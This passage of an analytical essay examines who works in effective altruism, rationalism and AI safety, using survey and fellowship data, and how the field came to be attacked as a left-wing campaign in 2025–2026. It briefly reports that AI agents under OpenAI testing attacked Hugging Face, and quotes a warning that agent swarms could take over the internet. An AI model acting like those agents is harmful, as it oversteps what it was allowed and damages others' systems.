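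or about 11 of 7,400 active members. A survey could therefore show that support for violence was extremely unusual in the movement, but it couldn't show that nobody in it was dangerous.

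## The social make-up of the field

Critics often picture effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers as young white men with elite educations and no religion. This is largely accurate, but less so for effective altruists than for rationalists, and less so for people now entering AI safety than for those already in the field.

### Effective altruists and rationalists

The figures for effective altruists come from Rethink Priorities' survey at the end of 2024, and those for rationalists from Scott Alexander's 2025 survey of his readers. The last column gives results from the 2024 General Social Survey.

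| | Effective altruists | Astral Codex Ten readers | American adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 68.8% | 87.8% | 44.6% |
| Women | 26.3% | 12.1% | 55.4% |
| White | 75% | 86.8% | 70.3% |
| Average age | 32.4 (median 31) | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| Graduate or professional degree | No figure | 50.6% | 14.3% |
| Not religious | Not asked in 2024 | 77% | 27% |

The comparison is rough. About 51% of American adults are women, so the 55.4% figure probably comes from unweighted answers. Both communities also have many members outside the United States, and Alexander's survey offers "white (non-Hispanic)" while the American survey offers only "white".

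Even so, one difference is too large to blame on the survey design. Only 0.6% of Alexander's readers were Black, compared with 17.6% of the Americans. In a random group of 100 readers, the chance that nobody is Black is

0.994<sup>100</sup> ≈ 55%.

A long argument about race and IQ can therefore easily take place among these readers without a single Black participant.

Most of the readers grew up with a religion and left it. About 66% had a Christian background and 11% a Jewish one, compared with 79% and 1% of American adults. Readers were about as likely to be married (44%) as other Americans (41%), despite being younger.

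About 30% of the effective altruists who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25, and almost 80% had attended one of the top 200. Oxford was the most common answer, and the movement has done much of its recruiting at universities like it. Effective altruists probably differ most from the people around them in diet. In total, 25.5% were vegan and another 20.3% were vegetarian, while both diets are rare in most Western countries.

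Just over a third of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain and 32% elsewhere in Europe. Only about 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries, where much of effective altruism's charity goes. Another 5.7% lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, so accounts of shared houses and tangled relationships in Berkeley describe a region where only a small share of effective altruists live.

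### Newer and older members

Rethink Priorities, which asks people when they first got involved, finds that recent recruits include more women and fewer white people than earlier ones. They were also older when they joined, at about 28 on average compared with 25 for the earliest members. An average of 28 is well above the typical undergraduate age, although the movement has a reputation for recruiting students.

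The movement may have begun to attract a wider range of people, or it may always have attracted them but lost them faster than white men. The figures on race are consistent with a change in recruitment, as the share of respondents who weren't white rose from 11.5% in 2017 to 25% in 2024. But the share who were women fell from 29.8% in 2018 to 26.3% in 2024. It should have risen if the movement had been recruiting more women and keeping them, so women have probably been leaving faster than men. The reports of sexual misconduct in 2023 may be one reason. When Rethink Priorities published these figures, it had not yet investigated who was leaving, and a change in who answers the survey could produce the same pattern.

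### AI safety researchers and other AI researchers

The alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey were mostly under 30. A heading in the report gives the share of men as 84%, but the text gives a ratio of nine men to each woman. Both figures can be right only if about 9% of respondents were women and another 7% gave a different answer or none. If everyone else was a woman, 84% would mean about five men to each woman. The sample of 125 would include about 12 women in the first case and 20 in the second.

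Better evidence on newcomers comes from MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs about 120 people at a time with experienced AI safety researchers. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. The table uses counts from MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* and covers applicants who gave their gender. "Passed" means an applicant met the mentors' standard.

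| Cohort | Applicants | Women among applicants | Women among those who passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2024–25 | 517 | 24% | 14 of 47 (30%) |
| Summer 2025 | 845 | 27% | 12 of 56 (21%) |
| Winter 2025–26 | 700 | 29% | 21 of 68 (31%) |
| Summer 2026 | 1,373 | 31% | 30 of 107 (28%) |

Over the four cohorts, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men passed, so the imbalance comes almost entirely from who applies. These figures exclude about 38% of the summer 2026 applicants, who gave no gender. The field's senior people are much more likely to be men. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 12 male mentors for every female mentor, compared with four male fellows for every female fellow.

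Estimates of the share of women in AI research vary with the sample. Among the published AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues, 85.3% were men and 10.4% were women, very close to AE Studio's figures. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) puts women at around 22% of the AI field. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), whose respondents included neuroscientists and linguists, 25% were women. Newcomers to AI safety are therefore probably no more male than AI researchers as a whole, and may be somewhat less so.

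The two groups are also similar in age and, as far as anyone can tell, religion. About 68% of the AI researchers Dreksler and colleagues surveyed were 35 or younger, and 61% chose the lowest of seven levels of religiosity. Critics who object to AI safety researchers' lack of religion would therefore have to object to it in other AI researchers too.

Education levels vary widely with the group surveyed. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, recruited largely through an academic conference, and 68% had a PhD or were working on one. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, only 20% of respondents had a PhD, and for 40% a bachelor's degree was the highest qualification. Among MATS applicants, the share with doctorates rose from 20% to 28% between summer 2024 and winter 2025–26, and the share with only a bachelor's fell from 44% to 35%. These figures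 come from a table in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, which nevertheless concludes that applicants are becoming less formally qualified. The table's figures for summer 2026 add up to only 75%, so they can't resolve the discrepancy.

All these figures leave out most of the field. Nobody seems to have published the demographics of the roughly 1,100 full-time staff counted in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, and no survey gives a usable racial breakdown of AI safety researchers. The field is growing fastest outside the old communities. By one count, 150 of 954 AI safety papers in 2026 had a link to the specialist safety organisations and funders, compared with five of nine in 2019.

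### Personality and moral values

Berg and colleagues also gave their respondents standard psychological questionnaires. On the Big Five personality traits, alignment researchers scored significantly higher than the general population on neuroticism (a tendency to feel negative emotions), openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. They scored about average on agreeableness, while effective altruists scored above average.

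On the moral questionnaire, alignment researchers scored high on compassion, which covers empathy, fairness and care for vulnerable people. As described earlier, they scored very low on traditionalism, and their liberty scores were spread out.

These results fit poorly with two of the accusations. Neoreactionaries prize authority and hierarchy, so a field full of secret neoreactionaries should score high on traditionalism. People who wanted humanity gone would be unlikely to say they care so much about the vulnerable. But the second point relies on self-description, and most people like to think of themselves as kind. Someone could also feel great compassion for future digital minds and little for their neighbours.

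Another result bears on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's charge that these communities worship intelligence. Asked which quality makes a person most effective, respondents expected about 2.5 times as many of their colleagues to choose high intelligence as actually did. They also underestimated how much others valued a strong work ethic and the ability to collaborate. Members therefore share Gebru and Torres's impression of the communities. That impression may come from the people who talk most, or respondents may have given the answer that sounded better.

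Fewer than 15% of the researchers had a strong taste for risk, and more than 70% were unusually willing to wait for a larger reward.

These findings are limited because the sample came almost entirely from LessWrong. The survey also compared respondents' personality scores with those of the group used to validate the questionnaire, rather than with people of the same age and education. Neuroticism tends to fall with age, so the researchers' youth could explain part of their high scores. Berg and colleagues report that women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI, and more likely to see it as coexistence. The sample included 12 to 20 women, so that difference could easily disappear in a larger one, though applicants to MATS show a similar pattern. Women who applied were more interested than men in AI governance and in research on cooperation, while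 men preferred studying the internal workings of models.

### Does a narrow membership create blind spots?

People notice problems that affect them, so a group of similar people may overlook the same things. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI risk, asked how a field without "brown people" could know what would benefit them. The article describes a March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race as mostly male and nearly all white. It also points out that women worry about AI more than twice as often as men do, yet few of them work in AI safety. In a 2024 survey that asked 17 prominent people in AI safety about the field's mistakes, one of the most common answers was that the field was too insular.

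*Whose Safety?* offers the most detailed evidence that AI safety research overlooks race. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 they counted as AI safety, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. These low counts partly reflect their definitions, which assigned most research on social bias in language models to AI ethics. They also read only titles and abstracts. Even in AI ethics, under 2% of papers named Black communities.

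Silva and Oduro's other finding, which is harder to dismiss, is that only three of 254 papers focused on race described the harm as a safety problem. Some of the 254 were about harm caused by safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, which can work badly for people who speak African American English. A researcher who grew up speaking it might well have noticed the problem sooner. But Silva and Oduro didn't record who wrote the papers, so they can't show that the field's membership caused the omission. Researchers of any background who define safety as preventing catastrophe would tend to leave work on such filters to others.

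The usual reply to criticism of the field's make-up is that AI safety researchers come from computer science, mathematics and physics, and resemble the people in those fields. This is true of gender, as the comparison with AI researchers shows, and Berg and colleagues called the gender ratio familiar from engineering. It may not be true of ethnicity, because 49% of the AI researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' sample came from Asia, while only 10% of effective altruists identified as Asian. AI safety researchers could be closer to either group, but the racial data needed to tell are missing.

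A social make-up similar to that of computer science also wouldn't protect the field from blind spots, since computer scientists may have the same ones. The similarity counts only against the suggestion that AI safety drives away women or attracts men for some special reason.

Researchers in a more balanced field may still overlook things. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) found that women made up 30 to 40% of language-technology researchers working on bias, fairness or ethics. Yet 87% of the researchers on those subjects worked in North America or Europe, compared with 73% of those on more technical subjects such as speech recognition or translation.

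The field's narrow social make-up also makes accusations against it easier to believe. When a conference with very few Black attendees invites a writer who has called for more policing of Black people, outsiders have little reason to assume that the organisers properly considered the offence this would cause. The same invitation from a more mixed group would still be objectionable, but someone in the group would have been more likely to object before it was sent.

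### Why the make-up is weak evidence of extremism

None of this shows that members hold extreme beliefs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of men and 1% of women in technical jobs hold some extremist view. In a group that is half male, 1.5% would hold it. In a group that is 85% male, the share would be

0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 1% = 1.85%.

In this example, men are twice as likely as women to be extremists, yet making the group overwhelmingly male raises the expected share of extremists by only about a third of a percentage point. Being young, irreligious or an Oxford graduate is similarly weak evidence that someone is an extremist, because so many harmless people share these traits.

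The Zizians were mostly young, vegan and good with computers, and so are many effective altruists. If a quarter of the movement's roughly 7,400 active members are vegan, that is about 1,900 people, and no one has linked more than a handful of them to violence.

Surveys have also asked people about their beliefs directly, so there is no need to guess them from demographics. Among the effective altruists who read Alexander, 25% viewed human biodiversity favourably. That figure is much better evidence about racism than the share who are white, which includes white people who rated human biodiversity 1 out of 5.

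### Widening recruitment

Athena, a ten-week mentorship programme for women in technical AI safety, has tried to bring more women into the field and keep them there. Its autumn 2025 round offered mentoring by established researchers and a retreat (*AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)*, 2025). The launch announcement, *Announcing Athena Women in AI Alignment Research*, cited studies on the benefits of diversity, which one reader criticised as weak. Another reader suggested a simpler reason for the programme, "we need everyone we can get". The founder, Claire Short, said she regretted emphasising the studies and that the programme was based mainly on interviews with women in the field, some of whom might otherwise leave.

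The second reader's argument is stronger because it depends only on some good researchers staying away, not on women thinking differently from men. If women have been leaving effective altruism faster than men, keeping them may matter as much as attracting them.

Black in AI Safety & Ethics, a fellowship that recruits people of colour, supported work on *Whose Safety?* by Silva, a critic of the field. The Frame Fellowship, which Singh co-founded, trains people to explain AI risk on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram to audiences unlikely to read LessWrong.

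MATS (2026) invited applicants "from a wide range of backgrounds and career stages" and moved from two cohorts a year to three. It pays a stipend and provides free housing, which helps people without savings, but its selection methods may matter more. An analysis of five cohorts (MATS, 2026) found that a commercial coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. Dropping the test, as the analysis recommends, could let in people from less technical backgrounds with little loss in the quality of selection. But the analysis also recommends showing reviewers which applicants have a reference from an AI safety organisation, because these references predicted selection better than the other types it compared. That would favour people who already know somebody in the field.

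Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that broadening the movement to address everybody's worries could distract it from extinction and squander the experts' credibility. But he was discussing mass politics, and a research group can hire a wider range of people without changing what it studies.

Efforts to recruit conservatives are much harder to find. Berg and colleagues warned that having so few could cause the problems familiar from universities, especially as more of the field's work involves persuading governments. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck have brought the cause conservative supporters, but no programme seems to do for conservative researchers what Athena does for women. About 16% of the AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues placed themselves to the right of the midpoint, so there are suitable people to recruit. Most Republican voters also tell pollsters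 that they want advanced AI paused, so indifference to the danger is probably not what keeps conservatives away.

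## Money, votes and the accusation of left-wing extremism

The shortage of conservatives in AI safety has made the field easy for its opponents in Washington to attack. Since 2023, American technology investors, joined later by officials in Donald Trump's second administration, have described AI safety as a left-wing, "woke" or "globalist" campaign. Surveys support part of this, since most effective altruists and alignment researchers lean left. But the accusers usually mean that a few rich donors manufactured the fear of AI and use it for political ends. Surveys of researchers can't test that stronger claim, so the evidence has to come from donations, election spending and public opinion.

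### What the accusers said from 2023 to 2025

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen explained the AI safety movement using an old economists' story about Prohibition, in which Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers because it made their trade profitable. He compared sincere believers in AI danger to the Baptists, and AI executives who wanted rules that would keep out competitors to the bootleggers. He also warned that safety rules would turn into controls on speech, as he thought had already happened on social media. That October he published a more openly political essay, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". It described a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology under names including "existential risk" and "tech ethics", and traced many of the campaign's ideas to communism.

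Trump administration officials at first preferred to argue that companies wanted regulation to hold back competitors. In February 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future rivals.

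David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's "AI and crypto czar", made this accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, had written that AI was "a real and mysterious creature", not a predictable machine. Sacks replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as 404 Media reported in *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they apply to. Sacks also accused Anthropic of trying to bring in "woke AI" through Democratic states. Dario Amodei responded with a blog post about the company's government contracts and its public support for Trump's AI plan, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025).

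Peter Thiel's version was religious. In private lectures in San Francisco that autumn, he argued that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute he had once helped to fund. Thiel fears that people frightened of a catastrophe will accept a world government that promises to prevent it. This fear has some basis, because Yudkowsky wants an international ban on dangerous AI. But states have signed treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons without merging into one government, and Thiel would need to explain why an AI treaty would be different.

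### The donors

Sacks made his fullest case in November 2025, when he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reported in the Fortune article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried. She put their combined spending on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion, and named Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy as by far the largest funder.

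The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's "America First" agenda, put the total at $5.9 billion over six years. The two figures measure different things. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), the larger one covers left-of-centre political causes, nonprofit grants, lobbying and undisclosed spending. A total that broad could include grants for malaria nets, so it is a poor guide to spending on AI.

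Some of the donors do support Democrats. Moskovitz pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump, and he was also a major investor in Anthropic's first fundraising round, as the Washington Examiner noted in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Bankman-Fried was one of the largest Democratic donors of 2022, although he later said he had secretly given about as much to Republicans. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, has played no prominent part in American party politics. The field depends heavily on a few people, and its largest donor, Moskovitz, opposes Trump.

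As evidence that the donors' money created the public's fears, Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI did more good than harm. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money". Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 published the same percentages alongside those for other countries, and optimism was about as low in Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%). Unless American donors also shaped opinion there, something else must explain why rich Western countries are wary.

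People's worries about AI don't fit Sacks's account well either. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. The Seismic Foundation found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, which supports him. If the donors were trying to make extinction the public's main worry, they had made little progress by 2025.

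Adelstein also pointed out that a rich person's agreement with a claim is no argument against it. By the same reasoning, Sacks's financial interests don't make him wrong, though they are a reason to check his evidence. He owns a venture capital firm and works in an industry that would gain from lighter regulation.

### A conservative group with safety money in its past

Critics have better evidence of disguised influence in the case of Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. It grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, whose early funding came from Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 the group hosted dozens of New Yorkers from the left and right. A month later it relaunched as a movement of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Trump ally who helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. More than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon,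 signed its letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release.

In Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel called the group "a censorship vehicle" built by the "Effective Altruist (EA) left". Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given money to the Center for AI Safety for several years. She said Humans First had become independent before she joined and had taken no money from him. She blamed the change of direction on how differently the left and right operate.

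Schachtel is right that the group began with a liberal donor's money, and readers of its letter had good reason to want to know that. But the Trump supporters who signed the letter presumably meant what they signed. Bannon has his own reasons for distrusting technology billionaires, and Kremer said she was worried about chatbots manipulating children.

The Bull Moose Project says that effective altruists hire Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover" while their staff, donors and agenda remain Democratic. This accusation is very hard to disprove, because it makes safety groups look partisan if they work only with Democrats and deceptive if they work with Republicans. A critic who reasons this way needs to say what a sincere attempt to work with both parties would look like.

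### Coxon's resignation and the alarm that followed

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of caring more about beating each other than about acting responsibly, PBS reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

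Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger's reply made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee.

People were already uneasy about AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and more than 1,000 employees of AI labs had endorsed finding ways to control the pace of development. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed that development needed pacing. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026)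 cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

Some critics thought Coxon had staged his departure. Ben Goertzel argued this in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). Goertzel's cosmist manifesto puts him, like the effective altruists, in Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's TESCREAL bundle. He described Coxon as a longtime "doomer" who belonged to the movement before he joined either company and timed his departure with help from its publicity network. Goertzel conceded that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

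If Goertzel is right, Coxon already feared AI when he went to work on it, and newspapers were wrong to describe him as a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and became alarmed. His resignation would then be less surprising, and weaker evidence that working inside a lab changes people's minds. But he still gave up his shares, and most campaigners plan their announcements so that people will notice them. Hubinger's agreement also doesn't depend on what Coxon believed three years earlier.

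### The administration's response

Trump replied on Monday 14 September with six posts on his social network. He wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China (Associated Press, in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He also called the technology's opponents "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" (AFP, in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026).

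Trump also made the dispute partisan. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), published by Axios, reports that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a "psyop" (psychological operation) connected to the coming election and to competition from freely available models.

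The Pentagon then criticized effective altruism by name. An account belonging to its technology office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Scribner (2026) confirmed both statements for Axios in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. By 17 September, Gold (2026) had reported for Semafor, in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, that the administration had cast effective altruists as the enemy.

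Press accounts sometimes also quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who early in 2026 accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He wrote this during a dispute over whether the military could use Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. The full text of his post is on the EA Forum in *Department of War*. It shows that the administration's hostility to effective altruism began months before Coxon resigned and arose partly from a quarrel over a contract.

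In the week of 21 September, a longer attack circulated inside the White House in a memo by a political adviser to Trump who is not on the White House staff. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained the memo and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and hypothetical future people over the living. The adviser also named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network, although he has repeatedly said he is not a member. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has also said she doesn't identify with the term.

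The memo is right that effective altruists send money abroad and that some of them care about shrimp. But neither is especially left-wing, since many people on the left want governments to look after their own workers first. Defenders of the movement cite malaria nets against the charge of racism, while the memo treats them as evidence of disloyalty. Torres, a critic from the left, also complains that the movement puts hypothetical people ahead of living ones.

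Critics on the left also kept attacking effective altruism during the backlash. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the New Republic in October, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". Critics on each side can find evidence for their accusations because the movement has mostly left-leaning members and several billionaire donors.

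Trump and Sacks also contradict each other. Sacks thinks AI companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors, while Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would call for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rule can't do both, but the two men may have different rules in mind. A reporting requirement might burden small firms most, while a limit on training would cost the leading companies a great deal. Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development is much closer to a limit on training, so profit is a less convincing explanation for it.

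Trump's government had also acted as if some of the danger were real. In the same posts, he boasted that his government had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and it had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Forlini found that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began, but with so much other alarming news, nobody can say what the attacks contributed.

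### Who drove the backlash online

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published by Model Republic on 25 September, Tyler Johnston investigated whether the backlash was an organised campaign. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and charted how often each appeared per day. The lines of attack included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities), and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

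All nine long predated Coxon's resignation, and each rose sharply just after it. Johnston concluded that an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups had produced and amplified much of the discussion. He named the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and Sacks's podcast. He also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, and by a few on the left who dismiss talk of extinction as corporate hype.

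Johnston has a side in this dispute. He founded The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against what it sees as irresponsible conduct by AI companies, and the people he studied were attacking its allies. He acknowledges the other side's best point, that many well-funded groups are trying to put their message about AI risk in front of the public.

His charts can't show coordination, because a news story can make many people post at once without any contact between them. Suppose that 50 people dislike AI regulation. On a quiet day each has a 4% chance of posting about it, and after a huge story the chance rises to 60%. The expected number of people posting is

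- on a quiet day: 50 × 0.04 = 2
- after the story: 50 × 0.60 = 30

A chart would show a fifteenfold jump even though nobody had organised anything. Johnston also found his accounts by searching for people making these attacks, so his sample was bound to contain the most active attackers. To show that the industry generated most of the backlash, someone would have to count all such posts, including those by people outside his sample, and measure how many readers each post reached.

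Sacks made the same mistake about the other side. When warnings about AI also multiplied within days, he inferred a "psyop", although a resignation that reached more than 100 million people would have been enough to explain them. In both cases, many of the people involved have political or financial ties to one another. Those ties make cooperation easy, but they also help explain why people who share an opinion or an employer would react the same way without being asked.

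Copied wording, payments or instructions would be better evidence of coordination. Independent writers reacting to the same news are less likely to choose the same phrases than to post on the same day. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026), published in January, looked for copied wording and reported that more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer, had posted suspiciously similar attacks on a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. However, the influencers might have copied one another.

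That bill also counts against calling AI safety "globalist". Many people in the field support restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, a policy long popular with Republican hawks. They also want international agreements, and in September Altman asked for the government's help with "international coordination". The word "globalist" fits much of the field if it means wanting treaties, but not if it means preferring to help China over the United States.

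### What the 2026 election spending shows

Election spending is a better test of political loyalty than slogans, because a group that helps the wrong candidate bears the consequences. In *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, Gage (2026) used federal filings compiled by Transformer to add up spending by political committees focused on AI. The total was $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from technology investors and their allies and $44.4 million, or 61%, from committees that want stricter rules. The accusers are therefore right that the people trying to restrain AI have a lot of money, and by this count those people outspent the industry's supporters.

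But the $44.4 million combines spending by two movements. AI safety committees want binding rules because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic. The committees that Gage calls "AI populists" think the problem is who controls the technology, and they want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the companies. Quoting the whole sum as AI safety money therefore counts spending by people who may not share the field's main concern.

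| Network | Who is behind it | Candidates Gage names | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future (against most regulation) | Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Backed candidates in both parties | Lost all three competitive races it chose, but won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th district |
| Public First (AI safety) | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm | Backed four Democrats and five Republicans | All four Democrats and one Republican won |
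| Guardrails Alliance (AI populist) | AI industry employees and teachers' unions | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |
| Tomorrow Together (AI populist) | Led by Rob Flaherty, from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |

The accusation of partisanship fits the populist committees quite well. Nine of the ten people they opposed were Republicans, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who was on both lists. The committees succeeded 11 times out of 11, counting Husted twice, but Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and many of those Republicans might have lost anyway.

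Public First does not fit the accusation of left-wing extremism. It ran one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans, and it supported Republican Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who won. In Florida's 25th district, it backed the Republican, Scott Singer, while Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. If AI safety were a front for the Democratic Party, we would expect each group to have backed the other candidate.

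These nine names don't show how Public First divided its money. It could have spent far more on its four Democrats than on its five Republicans, so a fair test would compare dollars. A Republican who wins a close race also helps his party control Congress on every other issue, so if the Republican committee were a disguise for a left-wing group, as critics could claim, it would have worked against that group's other goals.

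Committee spending reflects the decisions of a few strategists, who may support both parties because they need votes from both. Donations by ordinary employees would be better evidence of their politics. American campaigns must report the employer of anyone who gives more than $200, so a researcher could add up donations from the staff of Anthropic, METR or the Center for AI Safety. Nobody appears to have published such a count for the field as a whole.

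A count of political donations by employees of AI safety organisations would probably show a strong preference for Democrats, as the surveys of researchers' politics suggest. Employees of large technology companies have also given mostly to Democrats for years, so they would be the right comparison group. If 90% of the money from safety organisations' employees went to Democrats, compared with 85% from other software engineers, working on AI safety would explain very little of the preference. Donation records would also leave out everyone who gave nothing, and donors tend to be more partisan than their colleagues.

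### Could the accusation become truer?

Until recently, American liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI would end humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives. The gap opened because liberals became more worried, while conservatives' concern barely changed despite three years of being told that the fear was a left-wing invention.

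The change has made worried Americans as a group more liberal, but not overwhelmingly so. Suppose that in every 100 adults 28 are liberals and 35 are conservatives, which is close to what Gallup has found recently. The numbers worried about AI ending humanity would be

- in 2023: 0.42 × 28 ≈ 12 liberals and 0.45 × 35 ≈ 16 conservatives
- in 2026: 0.61 × 28 ≈ 17 liberals and 0.44 × 35 ≈ 15 conservatives

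Nearly as many conservatives as liberals worry about AI, so a politician who dismissed the worry as left-wing would be dismissing both groups. Support for particular policies also crosses party lines. In September, 63% of Republicans favoured a pause on advanced AI.

Opinion could divide further along party lines, because voters often take their view of an unfamiliar issue from politicians they trust, and Trump has now told his supporters where he stands. Conservatives who work on AI safety may find their friends consider the job disloyal, and conservative students may never apply. Only about 3% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey called themselves conservative, so the field's staff can't become much less conservative, but its donors, allies and public supporters could.

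Some campaigners think this would do little harm. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a LessWrong post, garrison (2026) argued that when a party takes up a popular cause, the party gains and the cause loses nothing. garrison cited Trump's retreat on unpopular tariffs after intense partisan criticism, and right-wing users who praised Bernie Sanders for opposing a company's surveillance cameras while insisting that they still disliked him. garrison also recommended funding groups on the right, since Trump may be the one person who could stop frontier AI development.

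Climate change is a less encouraging example, because it shows that a cause can stay popular and still lose half of the politicians it needs to pass lasting laws. Most Americans have worried about climate change for years, but the parties moved far apart on it, and a new administration now often reverses the last one's climate policies. Trump has already compared warnings about AI to what he calls the "Global Warming Scam".

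Four of the five Republicans whom Public First backed lost, which may also lead some donors to support only Democrats. But Republicans did very badly in close races in November 2026, whatever their views on AI, so these losses are a poor guide to whether supporting Republicans is worthwhile.
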